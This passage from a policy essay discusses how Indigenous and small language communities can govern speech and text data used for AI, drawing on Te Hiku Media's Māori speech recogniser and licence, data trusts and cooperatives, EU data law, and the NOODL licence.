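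Microsoft's role calls for some caution, because a company that trains language models has an interest in well-organised language data. The teams can still benefit from the incubator's training and bargain hard over their data if they keep the right to refuse Microsoft as well as everyone else.

United Nations bodies have also begun to connect data sovereignty with AI policy. The United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) summarises a September 2026 article in the UN's magazine that called for Indigenous peoples to have meaningful authority over how developers build AI with their languages and knowledge.

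### Objections to CARE

CARE is not a law, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Others can still enforce it. A funder can make it a condition of a grant, a repository can refuse a deposit, and a council can write it into a contract. Carroll hopes that the IEEE standard will give Native nations something to cite and a basis for binding policies. These measures work on people who want a grant, a place to publish or the community's help, but they do very little about a developer that has already scraped the data it needs.

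CARE is also vague. C3 says that communities should benefit "in an equitable manner", which could mean a free app or half the revenue. A company could hold two consultation meetings and say it follows CARE. Carroll and Herczog's team accepted that CARE needed detailed criteria, and noted that FAIR had taken eight years to go from first conception to an agreed way of measuring compliance. They hoped to do the same for CARE by 2022. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance now recommends a CARE Data Maturity Model for assessing institutions. Some vagueness will remain, because communities are supposed to decide what counts as a benefit. This is reasonable as long as they do decide, so a company that says it follows CARE should be able to name the body that agreed.

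Vagueness can also hinder the correction of model failures, because a cautious developer that can't tell what compliance involves may leave Indigenous data out entirely. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2021 that this would erase Indigenous peoples from future data and produce biased systems. They proposed putting the conditions for using the data and the contact for permission in a form that software can read. This would help a developer find the right person, but the developer would still have to spend months talking to them.

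Scientists may object that closed data makes research harder to check. If a team reports an excellent recogniser but the recordings are private, outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Supporters of CARE can reply that medical researchers already work with restricted records, and that a closed dataset can still have a thorough public description. This reply is good but incomplete, because outsiders can't test a claim by reading a description. A steward could answer much of the objection by running outsiders' models on its private recordings and publishing the scores.

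One set of principles may suit thousands of peoples badly. Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures in over 90 countries. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance responded to this problem in 2025 by describing CARE as a minimum standard and telling users to put local rules first where they exist. Its list of these rules covers Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the Pacific, the Sámi lands, Asia and the United States, but not Africa or Latin America, even though CARE's drafters met in Botswana. Peoples in those two regions are more likely to have the general principles applied to them, or to have to write their own rules first.

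Other groups have begun to borrow CARE. The alliance cites proposals to apply it to Roma people in genetics and to communities in wartime, and the UK Data Service considers it relevant to research with marginalised groups generally. In 2021 Carroll and Herczog's team cautioned against applying it in other settings before its criteria were ready. Collective benefit, responsibility and ethics would transfer fairly easily to people with Parkinson's or speakers of African American English. Authority to control is much harder to transfer, because CARE bases it on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves.

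## What happens when a community builds its own system?

Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station whose staff objected to Whisper, kept the whole process under its own control, which is more than CARE requires. It collected recordings, trained a speech recogniser and wrote a licence for anyone who wants to use the result.

### From a radio archive to a speech recogniser

Five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand collectively own Te Hiku Media, which dates from 1990. In May 2013 it met elders and other native speakers to plan for the digital era, according to Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). The elders wanted the station's archive put online, where their own people could hear it, instead of kept on cassettes in boxes. This mattered because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North.

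Te Hiku then digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing native speakers by hand took too long, so it decided to train a speech recogniser. It first explained the plan to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. A few elders couldn't supply enough speech, and the training data also had to include children, middle-aged people and second-language learners.

In 2018 Te Hiku therefore ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). On average, each person contributed only about 80 phrases, or seven and a half minutes of speech. Te Hiku told contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would act as guardian of the recordings. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who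 joined the project, said that only a Māori organisation could have done it. The Illinois project took more than two years to enrol fewer people, but it asked much more of each one, and people with particular medical conditions are harder to find.

Companies soon wanted Māori speech too. ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* describes an American translation company that asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team regarded the request as "indigenous data theft". *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that the community had to keep companies from getting the campaign dataset.

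Te Hiku had two main reasons to refuse. The first was economic. Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, argued that companies would profit from the data by selling services built on Māori knowledge back to Māori. The Māori technologist Amber Craig made the same argument in November 2026, as Hill (2026) reported in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. The second reason was that people with no connection to the language would shape its future through their tools. A free product or a share of the revenue might address the economic objection but not the one about control.

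Public money made it easier for Te Hiku to refuse. Ka Hao, a government fund, paid for the first recogniser, and in 2019 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment agreed to fund a larger project, Papa Reo. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as a seven-year programme to build language tools that smaller Indigenous communities could also use. It was the only project in its funding scheme that a university did not lead.

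Te Hiku also had technical help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, which worked on the first transcription tool. That tool started from a free Mozilla model. Te Hiku later switched to free NVIDIA software and trained its models on eight NVIDIA A100 chips, in a building that Mahelona called "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling".

### How accurate is it?

NVIDIA reports that Te Hiku's system transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82% accuracy. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the system gets about one word in 12 wrong in Māori and more than one in six wrong in bilingual speech. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, does not describe the test behind these figures.

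Te Hiku's staff report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) that they measure word error rate on a benchmark they built themselves. The rate fell from 27% to 10% as they moved to a newer type of model and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Nobody outside Te Hiku has confirmed these numbers, but its staff had good reason to make the test hard, since they wanted to transcribe their own elders.

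They also don't treat the WER as decisive. In the Far North, many native speakers pronounce "wh", which is usually an "f" sound, as "h". They say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo* ("listen"), but the spelling stays the same. One new version of the model had a better WER but had started to get this spelling wrong, writing *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

Te Hiku's team suspected that 930 hours of added English, with words like "happy", had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They held back the release and added about 90 hours of campaign recordings with more regional variation, along with over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the spelling, and the word error rate (WER) improved again. A company that watched only the WER would probably have released the faulty model. This is decent evidence that community control can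 improve a product, though it is only one case, reported by Te Hiku itself.

Outside systems have improved a lot since Whisper. *BuzzASR* (2026) lists Māori error rates of 17.2% for Whisper, 9.0% for an earlier Meta system and 7.8% for the largest version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR. The last figure is similar to Te Hiku's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different recordings and perhaps from different ways of counting errors.

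Outside systems may well have caught up on clear, standard Māori, but it is much less certain that they have done so on elders' speech, Far North pronunciation or bilingual conversation. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* tested Whisper on interviews that mixed English with te reo Māori, Cantonese and Taishanese, and some versions were poor even at detecting the parts that weren't in English. Te Hiku could settle much of the question by running Meta's model, which anyone can download, on its private benchmark.

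### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Kaitiakitanga means roughly guardianship, and a kaitiaki is a guardian. Te Hiku says that it looks after the recordings people give it but does not own them, and its Kaitiakitanga licence tries to put this into a form that outsiders can sign. There are several versions. The main ones are Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* and Te Hiku Media's licence for the Rongo app. In all three, Te Hiku keeps guardianship of the tool, but the terms for recordings differ:

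| Tool | Guardian of the recordings | Agreed uses of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo API, which lets other software use Te Hiku's models | Whoever submits them | Improving the service, if the guardian offers them |
| Kaituhi, a transcription website | Whoever uploads them | Sharing within the guardian's organisation, or improving the service if the guardian offers them |
| Rongo, a pronunciation app | Te Hiku, but only for recordings the user chooses to share | Improving Te Hiku's models, and Māori-led research on pronunciation |

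Rongo runs on the user's phone, so Te Hiku receives nothing unless the user shares it. Te Hiku promises to use shared recordings only in ways that fit Māori customs and help revive the language.

The prohibitions apply to people who use the tools. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that the API licence prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The Kaituhi version also forbids using the website to build language models. Without these clauses, a company could run thousands of hours of scraped audio through Te Hiku's recogniser and train a competing recogniser on the transcripts.

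Te Hiku does not release its Māori data openly, but it considers requests. It follows tikanga (Māori customs and protocols) in deciding who gets access, and applicants for the API must first sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that Te Hiku's small team can't answer everyone and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Any benefit from the data is supposed to go back to its source and to Te Hiku's work on the language.

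Finally, the licence is a "living license", which Te Hiku can change as it sees fit. This is useful when technology changes quickly, but contributors have to trust Te Hiku's future leaders as well as its present ones. A company's lawyers will also find it hard to predict what tikanga permits. Te Hiku would probably accept that uncertainty, since a vague clause leaves the decision with the guardian.

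Te Hiku has more authority over its own archive than over the campaign recordings, because it answers to five tribes and the recordings came from all over the country. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, points out that no single body represents Māori, each tribe is autonomous, and most tribes do not elect representatives. He adapted Te Hiku's licence into separate versions for families, clans, tribes and other groups. These versions let anyone use and share the data for free with the licence attached, but not sell it or use it commercially.

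According to Digital.govt.nz, a New Zealand government lab made the licence the default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, and writes the terms into the images and videos themselves so that the terms don't get lost. About 20 Māori radio stations share Te Hiku's platform, and each controls access to its own material. Te Hiku has published much more about its principles than about which requests it grants or refuses. No court appears to have ruled on the licence.

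The licence binds only the people who sign it, so it can't stop others from scraping the data, and the law offers little protection against this. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

### A synthetic voice from one speaker

A smaller Māori project shows how little data some tools need. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded one speaker, the translator and educator Ngaringi Katipa, and got 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable speech. One speaker was enough because a synthetic voice only has to sound like one person, whereas a speech recogniser has to work for everyone who uses it.

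Eng first converted the text into a description of its sounds, using free software whose Māori rules he adapted. This step matters because vowel length can distinguish Māori words, such as *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). He then compared three free voice models and chose one that runs offline. The voice's word error rate, a measure of intelligibility, was 6.78%, which isn't comparable with the error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser. When 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the voice from the real Katipa, they were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

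Google paid for much of this with an unsolicited, unconditional gift. Keegan was grateful, but he argued in University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) that Māori can't rely on a large international company to save their language. He said in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (2026) that Māori language and knowledge were "too important to hand over". A Wellington company donated hosting and computing for a year, after which someone will have to pay for them.

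By May 2026 the synthetic voice was ready, but Keegan had not released the model publicly. He says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law. From a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because she inherited it from her ancestors and protects it for her grandchildren. He was therefore discussing guardianship with her three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. Guardianship by the tribes seems like a good arrangement if Katipa keeps her own veto, since anyone misusing the synthetic voice could make it sound as if she had said things she never said.

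### Vavanagi and the scale of community involvement

Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers, who have far fewer resources than Te Hiku. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform that began in a WhatsApp group, where members wondered whether AI could speed up Bible translation. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built it with AI coding assistants. The technology cost less than $20.

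So far, 77 translators have produced 12,124 pairs of English and Hula sentences, some with voice recordings, and four reviewers check them. The translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks. Members in the cities, who often have more money but use less Hula, pay into a pool from which translators in the village receive 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina. Donations are usually 10 to 100 kina, so a few dozen would cover it.

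Olewale and colleagues also propose a scale of community involvement, based on who started a project, who designed it, who runs it and who governs the data:

| Level | The community's role |
|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders consult it but run the project |
| 2 | Members give data or feedback, while outsiders plan and control the work |
| 3 | Members run the daily work on a design from outside |
| 4 | Outsiders start the project, but the community substantially reshapes it |
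| 5 | The community starts, runs and governs everything |

Olewale and colleagues put Vavanagi at level 5. The scale is useful because people who call their project "community-based" have to specify which decisions the community makes. But the rating is a self-assessment, and level 5 doesn't mean full independence. Vavanagi's data is stored in Firebase, a Google cloud service, so it would not satisfy the possession principle in OCAP.

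The scale also doesn't measure whether the technology works. Te Hiku would probably count as level 5 too, and it has a working recogniser, while the Hula project has not yet trained a model. Vavanagi is good evidence that a small community can collect text quickly and cheaply, but not yet that it can correct a model's failure.

### What other communities would need

Te Hiku had been broadcasting for nearly three decades when it asked the public for recordings. It also had an archive, years of state funding, its own chips and, by 2024, a team of 11 working on data science. Kukutai adds that New Zealand is an unusually favourable place for such a project because Māori are about 17% of the population, tribes have real political and economic influence, and the country's founding treaty upholds Māori authority over their treasures, which many take to include data.

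Free models and AI coding assistants now let one student or motivated community member do some of the work that once took a team. NVIDIA reports that Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk in Canada have started similar projects. But software can't replace an institution that people already trust. Speakers of a dialect with no radio station or council would have to create one first, and people with Parkinson's may share little besides a diagnosis. Communities like these will usually need to work with a partner, as Howard University did with Google.

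Building a separate system also has a drawback for speakers, who will keep using products that the community doesn't control. Someone who dictates into a phone relies on a model trained on whatever data the company could collect without Te Hiku. Te Hiku's data improved Whisper, so withholding it probably makes general-purpose models work less well for Māori speakers. The loss is likely to be small for standard written Māori, which ChatGPT already writes fluently, and larger for elders' speech and regional dialects.

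A community can reduce this loss without giving up its archive. Te Puni Kōkiri, the government's Māori development ministry, describes a woman who relies on a device to speak and wants a Māori voice for it. Te Hiku agreed to explore putting its synthetic voice into such devices, which would help her without giving the manufacturer any recordings. *#tereo* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Google worked with the Māori Language Commission to make Google Maps pronounce Māori place names more accurately.

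The choice is harder for Hula speakers. Companies already had enough Māori data to offer a mediocre service, so Te Hiku could refuse them without leaving Māori speakers with nothing to use. A company is unlikely to find much Hula online. If the community keeps its sentences private and can't train a good model itself, its members may get no speech or translation tools at all.

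## Can data trusts and cooperatives bargain for a group?

Hula speakers may never be able to train a good model themselves, but they could try to get better terms from a developer by bargaining as a group. One speaker has little to bargain with, because a developer can usually find another. A body that controlled the recordings of a thousand speakers might be able to ask for money, limits on use or a say in what the developer builds. Data trusts and data cooperatives are two of the best-known proposals for such a body.

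### How a trust works

In a legal trust, someone holds something valuable for another person's benefit. A grandmother might transfer a house to a solicitor, who must rent it out and spend the rent on her grandchildren's schooling. She is the settlor, the solicitor is the trustee and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. The solicitor legally owns the house but can't live in it or sell it cheaply to a friend, and the grandchildren can sue if the solicitor does either.

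Trustees owe their beneficiaries a duty of loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence explain that trustees may take a fee for their work but may not let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If a beneficiary brings a claim, the trustee must show that they acted loyally and prudently.

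Data is harder to hold in trust than a house, because anyone with access can copy it and the trustee may never get the copies back. A legal report commissioned in 2019 by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that data can't be the kind of property a trust needs. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that this doesn't matter, because trusts hold rights. A solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account, for example, holds a right to payment from the bank. A data trustee could similarly hold people's legal rights to see their data, move it or have it deleted.

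This seems right in principle, but Delacroix and Lawrence accept that EU data protection law did not yet let people transfer those rights to someone else, so legislators would have to change it. The rights are also limited, because a company can sometimes refuse to delete data, and the right to move data covers only what the person provided under a contract or by consent.

A trust for a new speech dataset raises fewer legal doubts, because trusts commonly hold copyright and other intellectual property. Contributors could transfer the copyright in their recordings to trustees before any developer had a copy. The trustees would then license the recordings and could sue a developer that broke the licence. In the Channel Islands, organisers could also use a foundation, a regulated legal body that can hold data and has a guardian to oversee it. Doubts about whether data can be trust property therefore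 matter most when a company already has the data.

### Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal

Delacroix and Lawrence call their trusts "bottom-up" because the people the data describes would set them up and benefit from them, making these people both settlors and beneficiaries. It would work roughly like this:

1. The founders write the trust's terms, which might allow only medical research or aim for the highest price.
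2. Members place their data rights in the hands of independent trustees.
3. The trustees negotiate with companies, hospitals and others that want the data. They share it with those who accept the terms and withdraw it from those who break them.
4. Members who dislike the results move their rights to another trust.

The company that collects the data can't be the trustee, because it would owe loyalty to its shareholders as well as to the trust's members. Delacroix and Lawrence compare this to a doctor who prescribes a drug while holding shares in its manufacturer.

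Data rights could be much more useful if people pooled them. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received a request from anyone to see their own data, although people had held that right for over 15 years. A trustee could send thousands of requests at once. British land societies of the 19th century are a precedent, since they helped people without property acquire the land they needed to vote.

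Delacroix and Lawrence want many competing trusts, so that people can choose one that suits their attitude to risk. This is attractive for an individual but weakens the group's bargaining position. If one trust for dialect speakers forbids commercial use and another permits it, a developer can go to the second and train a model that recognises the speech of both trusts' members.

### Trusts, cooperatives and other arrangements

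People use "data trust" loosely, and many bodies with that name are not legal trusts. A group could also form a cooperative that its members own, or a union that negotiates for them. It could run a data commons under shared rules, or sign a contract with a university, as the arrangement with Howard University shows. These are the usual differences, though the details depend on the law and the founding documents:

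| Arrangement | Who decides | Who owes duties to whom | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Trustees owe loyalty to the beneficiaries | Withdraws their rights, if the terms allow it |
| Cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, and the board they elect | Directors owe duties mainly to the cooperative | Resigns and withdraws data under its rules |
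| Union | Members and the negotiators they elect | Officers owe duties to the union and its members | Resigns and deals with developers alone |
| Data commons | The community, under rules it has agreed | Depends on the legal body that runs it | Stops contributing, but may be unable to withdraw earlier data |
| University steward | The university, within its contracts | The university owes each party what its contract promises | Asks the university to delete the recordings, if the consent form allows it |

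A group can combine features of a trust and a cooperative. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that a trust's terms could require the trustees to consult members continuously. The trust would then work much like a cooperative but keep the stricter duty of loyalty that trustees owe. This would suit a community whose members want a real say but worry that an elected board might favour its friends.

### What became of the early projects

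The British government paid for an early test of data trusts, run by the Open Data Institute (ODI). The ODI says three pilots took place between December 2018 and March 2019. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that one looked at sharing video and audio from the wild to reduce illegal wildlife trade. Another looked at food waste, and the third at energy use, parking and electric-vehicle charging in the London borough of Greenwich.

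The ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure for the independent stewardship of data, a much broader category than a legal trust. The pilots explored whether such structures would be useful, and mostly concerned data that organisations held. They did not test whether individuals could get better terms from a technology company. The ODI reported "huge demand" from organisations to explore data trusts, but this is weak evidence that people would join one or that developers would pay it.

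The most famous proposal came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that wanted to build a sensor-filled district on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018 it proposed an independent civic data trust to approve the collection and use of data there. Critics objected that a company was designing the body that would regulate it. The trust would also have covered passers-by, who would have had little chance to negotiate before entering the district. Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land, had the trust removed from the plan in 2019, before it had made any decisions. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

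The Data Trusts Initiative (DTI, 2021) stayed closer to Delacroix and Lawrence's idea, describing a trust as a way for individuals to pool their data rights so that trustees can make decisions for them. It later supported pilots, including one for family doctors' records and one for a Scottish study following children from birth. None of them appears to have become a body that negotiates with AI developers.

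MIDATA, a health-data cooperative founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people keep health data in a personal account and decide which studies may use it. People can also join the cooperative and vote on how it is run. MIDATA does not pay people for data and reinvests any surplus. Salus, a cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, wrote a licence that lets people give data to health research under a common set of terms. Both give people more control than a standard consent form, but a cooperative in which everyone chooses for themselves is poorly placed to withhold data as a group.

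### The EU's Data Governance Act

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 tried to encourage such bodies by creating an official label, "data altruism organisation", for non-profits that collect data people donate for purposes such as medical research. In March 2025, the Spanish version of the European Commission's public register, *Registro de la UE de organizaciones reconocidas de gestión de datos*, listed one organisation. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reported in May that there was still only one, and that the Commission had given up on writing detailed rules for the scheme.

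That organisation is Datalog, a Barcelona association that lets people and organisations donate data about city life. The Spanish government's data portal still used Datalog as its example in July 2026 (datos.gob.es, 2026), so the number of registered organisations has probably stayed small.

A data altruism organisation would be a poor way to negotiate payment, because under the legal definition people can receive only compensation for the costs of sharing their data (avance.digital.gob.es, *Data Altruism Organisations*). It could still insist on privacy or research-only use, but a group that wants its members to earn money needs a different kind of organisation.

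The Act's other category, data intermediation services, suits group bargaining better. It includes data cooperatives, whose role under the Act includes negotiating terms for members before those members consent. Take-up has been disappointing here too. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counted 27 registered intermediaries of all kinds, compared with an expected 100 to 150. The shortfall is partly due to some governments being late to appoint the authorities that register intermediaries.

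The European Commission also blames the rules, which require an intermediary to run its service through a separate legal entity and limit what it can do with the data. The Commission estimates an intermediary's fixed costs at about €250,000 a year, including roughly €40,000 for the separate entity. In November 2025 it therefore proposed dropping the separate-entity requirement and making registration voluntary, as part of a plan to repeal the Act and move what remains into another law.

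MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* argues that this misses the main problem, a lack of support from governments and the Commission itself. The Commission's own figures are some evidence for this, because an intermediary that saved €40,000 would still need €210,000 every year. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let public bodies fund intermediaries and altruism organisations, which could help more.

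None of this was law when member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were far apart on the wider package.

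### When does withholding data work?

*Data Leverage* (2020), by the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and his colleagues, defines data leverage as the power people have over companies that depend on their data. It discusses three ways to use that power. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give good data to a competitor.

People who want a speech recogniser to understand them have little reason to poison its training data, since they would be damaging a tool they hope to use. If they strike instead, they can still contribute later. But a company can keep using a model it has already trained. Vincent and colleagues note that a strike's effect therefore depends on how far the law forces companies to retrain or delete their models.

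A strike's effect also depends on the learning curve, which is how a model's error rate changes with the amount of training data. The first recordings usually help much more than later ones. Suppose that the error rate E falls with the number of contributors n like this, where c is a constant:

E = c × n^(−0.3)

The exponent is only an illustration, but curves of this shape are common. If half the contributors went on strike, the error rate would rise by about 23%, and if 90% did, it would roughly double. Doubling the error rate would be a serious loss of quality, but a developer might still prefer it to the group's terms.

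A data strike is even harder to win when the developer needs only a small sample. If N people could contribute and the developer needs data from K of them, the strike succeeds only if fewer than K contribute. The share who refuse must therefore be greater than 1 − K/N.

For a small language community like the Hula, N is about 10,000. Meta aimed for ten hours of speech from ten people in each language it commissioned, so K could be as low as ten. More than 99.9% of speakers would then have to refuse to block the project. Fewer refusals might be enough in practice, because the developer also needs accurate transcripts and far fewer people may be able to write the language well. If only the 77 people who have translated sentences for Vavanagi could transcribe the speech, 68 of them could block the project by refusing. People who know each other from a WhatsApp group might well manage that, especially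 if the community had agreed on its terms beforehand.

The Hula's larger problem is that the developer may leave their language out. The community has more leverage if the company has promised to support hundreds of languages, or if a government is paying for the work. Otherwise its best option may be Vincent and colleagues' third lever, which here would mean offering its sentences to a university or a rival company that accepts its terms, in exchange for a translation tool.

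A large dialect group has the opposite problem. Developers are eager to serve a group of, say, ten million customers, but a trust can hardly stop them from finding contributors outside it. A real trust would probably sign up less than 1% of the group. Even if 99.99% joined and kept every promise, 1,000 people would remain outside, nearly twice as many as the 524 whose recordings the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge used.

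A data trust for a large group can sell developers natural speech that is already transcribed and checked for consent. Developers may license such a dataset because this work is slow. The trust could also supply speakers to test new models each year. But it can't charge much more than a developer would spend collecting the data independently, and strict limits on use deter developers just as a higher price would. The trust's bargaining power therefore comes mainly from the quality of its service.

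People with a medical condition may be better placed to bargain than either group, because patient organisations control one of the easiest ways to reach them. If the organisations that recruited for the Speech Accessibility Project had jointly refused to help until the developers accepted certain terms, the project would have found far fewer participants, whatever individual patients thought. Patient organisations wouldn't need to own any data to bargain this way.

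Competition law may limit joint bargaining over price, because independent sellers can break it by agreeing on a price. The American exemption for labour unions may not cover people who license recordings. A single trust that owns a dataset and sets its own price probably faces less legal risk than many separate owners who agree on a price.

### Costs, take-up and funders

The European Commission's estimate of €250,000 a year is for a company with several staff, so a small trust with volunteer trustees and free hosting could cost much less. But €250,000 would pay more than 1,000 contributors at the Speech Accessibility Project's rate of $180, and a community might reasonably prefer those payments to a trust. A trust for one small dataset will rarely be worth the expense. Several communities could share lawyers and servers while keeping separate terms, or an existing organisation could act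 as the trust.

Even with shared costs, a data trust needs a steady income. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that new intermediaries will run into many of the old problems unless they have clear mandates, lasting resources and rules they can enforce. The ODI pilots had only a few months, but a trust that licenses recordings to developers must still be operating years later to notice a breach and go to court.

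Low take-up is a more serious problem, because a trust with few members has little to offer developers and can't easily claim to represent a community. Most people have no reason to join a body that manages a vague set of data rights for an uncertain benefit. The EU's experience supports this worry, although many of its intermediaries serve businesses, so it doesn't show how speakers of a struggling language would respond. But Te Hiku recruited about 2,500 people in ten days for something specific that many Māori wanted. A trust should probably start the same way, with one useful project and an organisation that people already know. *Terms of Care* (2026) examined how such organisations make decisions, through interviews with project leads at three disability organisations about consent, conflicts over sharing information, and formal tools such as board votes.

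Whoever pays for a trust may come to control it. The duty of loyalty forbids trustees from favouring a funder, but a trustee whose salary depends on one technology company will find it hard to refuse that company a licence. Members may also not know enough to sue. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* argues that data trusts may be most valuable where data has many possible uses and people disagree about them. In those cases, a funder can quietly influence decisions because almost any choice will have some supporters.

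A trust can reduce this risk by publishing its accounts and its reasons for granting each licence, and by barring funders from choosing trustees. Receiving several years' funding in advance, or having multiple funders with different interests, also helps. A community with only one willing funder could still accept the money if the contract guaranteed payment even when the trustees refused that funder a licence.

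## Do community data licences return benefits?

A licence can give a community some of the protection of a data trust for less money, because a trust has to pay staff and lawyers for years. The community writes its terms once and attaches them to a dataset, and anyone who uses the data is supposed to follow them. Two recent African licences, NOODL and Esethu, use this method to get money or other help from wealthy users. Their designers were unhappy that standard open licences offer everyone the same terms.

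### The argument over open licences

The best-known open licences come from the non-profit Creative Commons. With CC0, the owner gives up every right they legally can, so anyone can use the data for any purpose. With CC BY, users must credit the owner. Neither licence lets the owner require more from a large company than from a student.

Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, tell a story about four Africans who build annotated text collections in 20 languages. Their funder applies CC0. Soon afterwards, a global technology company uses the collections to make a translation tool, which it sells at a price that local schools, start-ups and the contributors can't afford. The story is an illustration drawn from conversations with African developers, not a documented case. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

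1. An open licence gives every user the same permission.
2. To turn data into a product, a user also needs computing power, engineers and money.
3. Large foreign companies have far more of these than African start-ups do.
4. So large foreign companies will usually gain most from open data, and may win the market before a local product exists.
5. It is unfair to treat such unequal users alike.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the fourth is plausible. Okorie and Omino base the fifth on a 2022 case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not require blind readers to get the same permission as everyone else, because the requirement hurt them much more. The comparison is limited because blind readers could not get the books, whereas an African start-up can already download CC0 data for free. The start-up lacks computing power, and charging its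 rivals will help it get more only if some of the payment reaches it.

One advantage of open licences is that nobody has to negotiate, which matters most to a start-up that can't afford a lawyer. The AI consortium MLCommons argues in *Datasets* that new businesses and products need data with permissive licences. Its example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that cost less than half a million dollars and arguably gave rise to modern machine learning. A company that copies a dataset also leaves it intact for everyone else. If the company then offers a free speech recogniser, speakers benefit even though the company keeps all the profit.

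Critics of NOODL made a related objection, that it would restrict access to something everyone should share, but a licence with conditions makes more data available when a community would otherwise share nothing. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Namibian project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations. The team did not release them because there was no licence suited to African data that would have benefited the people who made them.

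### How NOODL works

Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) with Melissa Omino of CIPIT, a centre at Strathmore University. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing a community, as Okorie explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*. They launched the licence in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*.

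NOODL's terms depend on the user's country. Anyone in a country that the World Bank does not class as high-income can use the data for free. These users must credit the creators, and if they share a modified version, they must use the same licence (known as share-alike). Users in high-income countries must also give the provider a benefit before they start using the data. The provider decides what to ask for, such as money, access to computers, training or a role in building the product.

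The designers also offer a Split Sheet, on which a dataset's creators agree at the outset who is contributing what and what percentage of the whole each contribution represents. This should make it easier to divide credit and payments. But the sheet covers only people who worked on the dataset, so the community still has to decide what other speakers should get.

It is unclear what commercial use NOODL allows. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. But Okorie and Omino write that users from developing countries may use the data commercially only outside developing countries, and CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* gives the same account. If they are right, a Kenyan start-up could sell a dictation app for a Kenyan language in Sweden but not in Kenya, where nearly all its customers live,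 and would be better off with data under CC0, which would let it sell in both countries.

### Undefined benefits

Tarkowski is sympathetic to NOODL in his April 2026 assessment for the think tank Open Future, which was commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, a funder of the licence's design. He describes NOODL as an experiment with a single dataset, doubts that communities can enforce it, and finds its rules on benefits underdeveloped.

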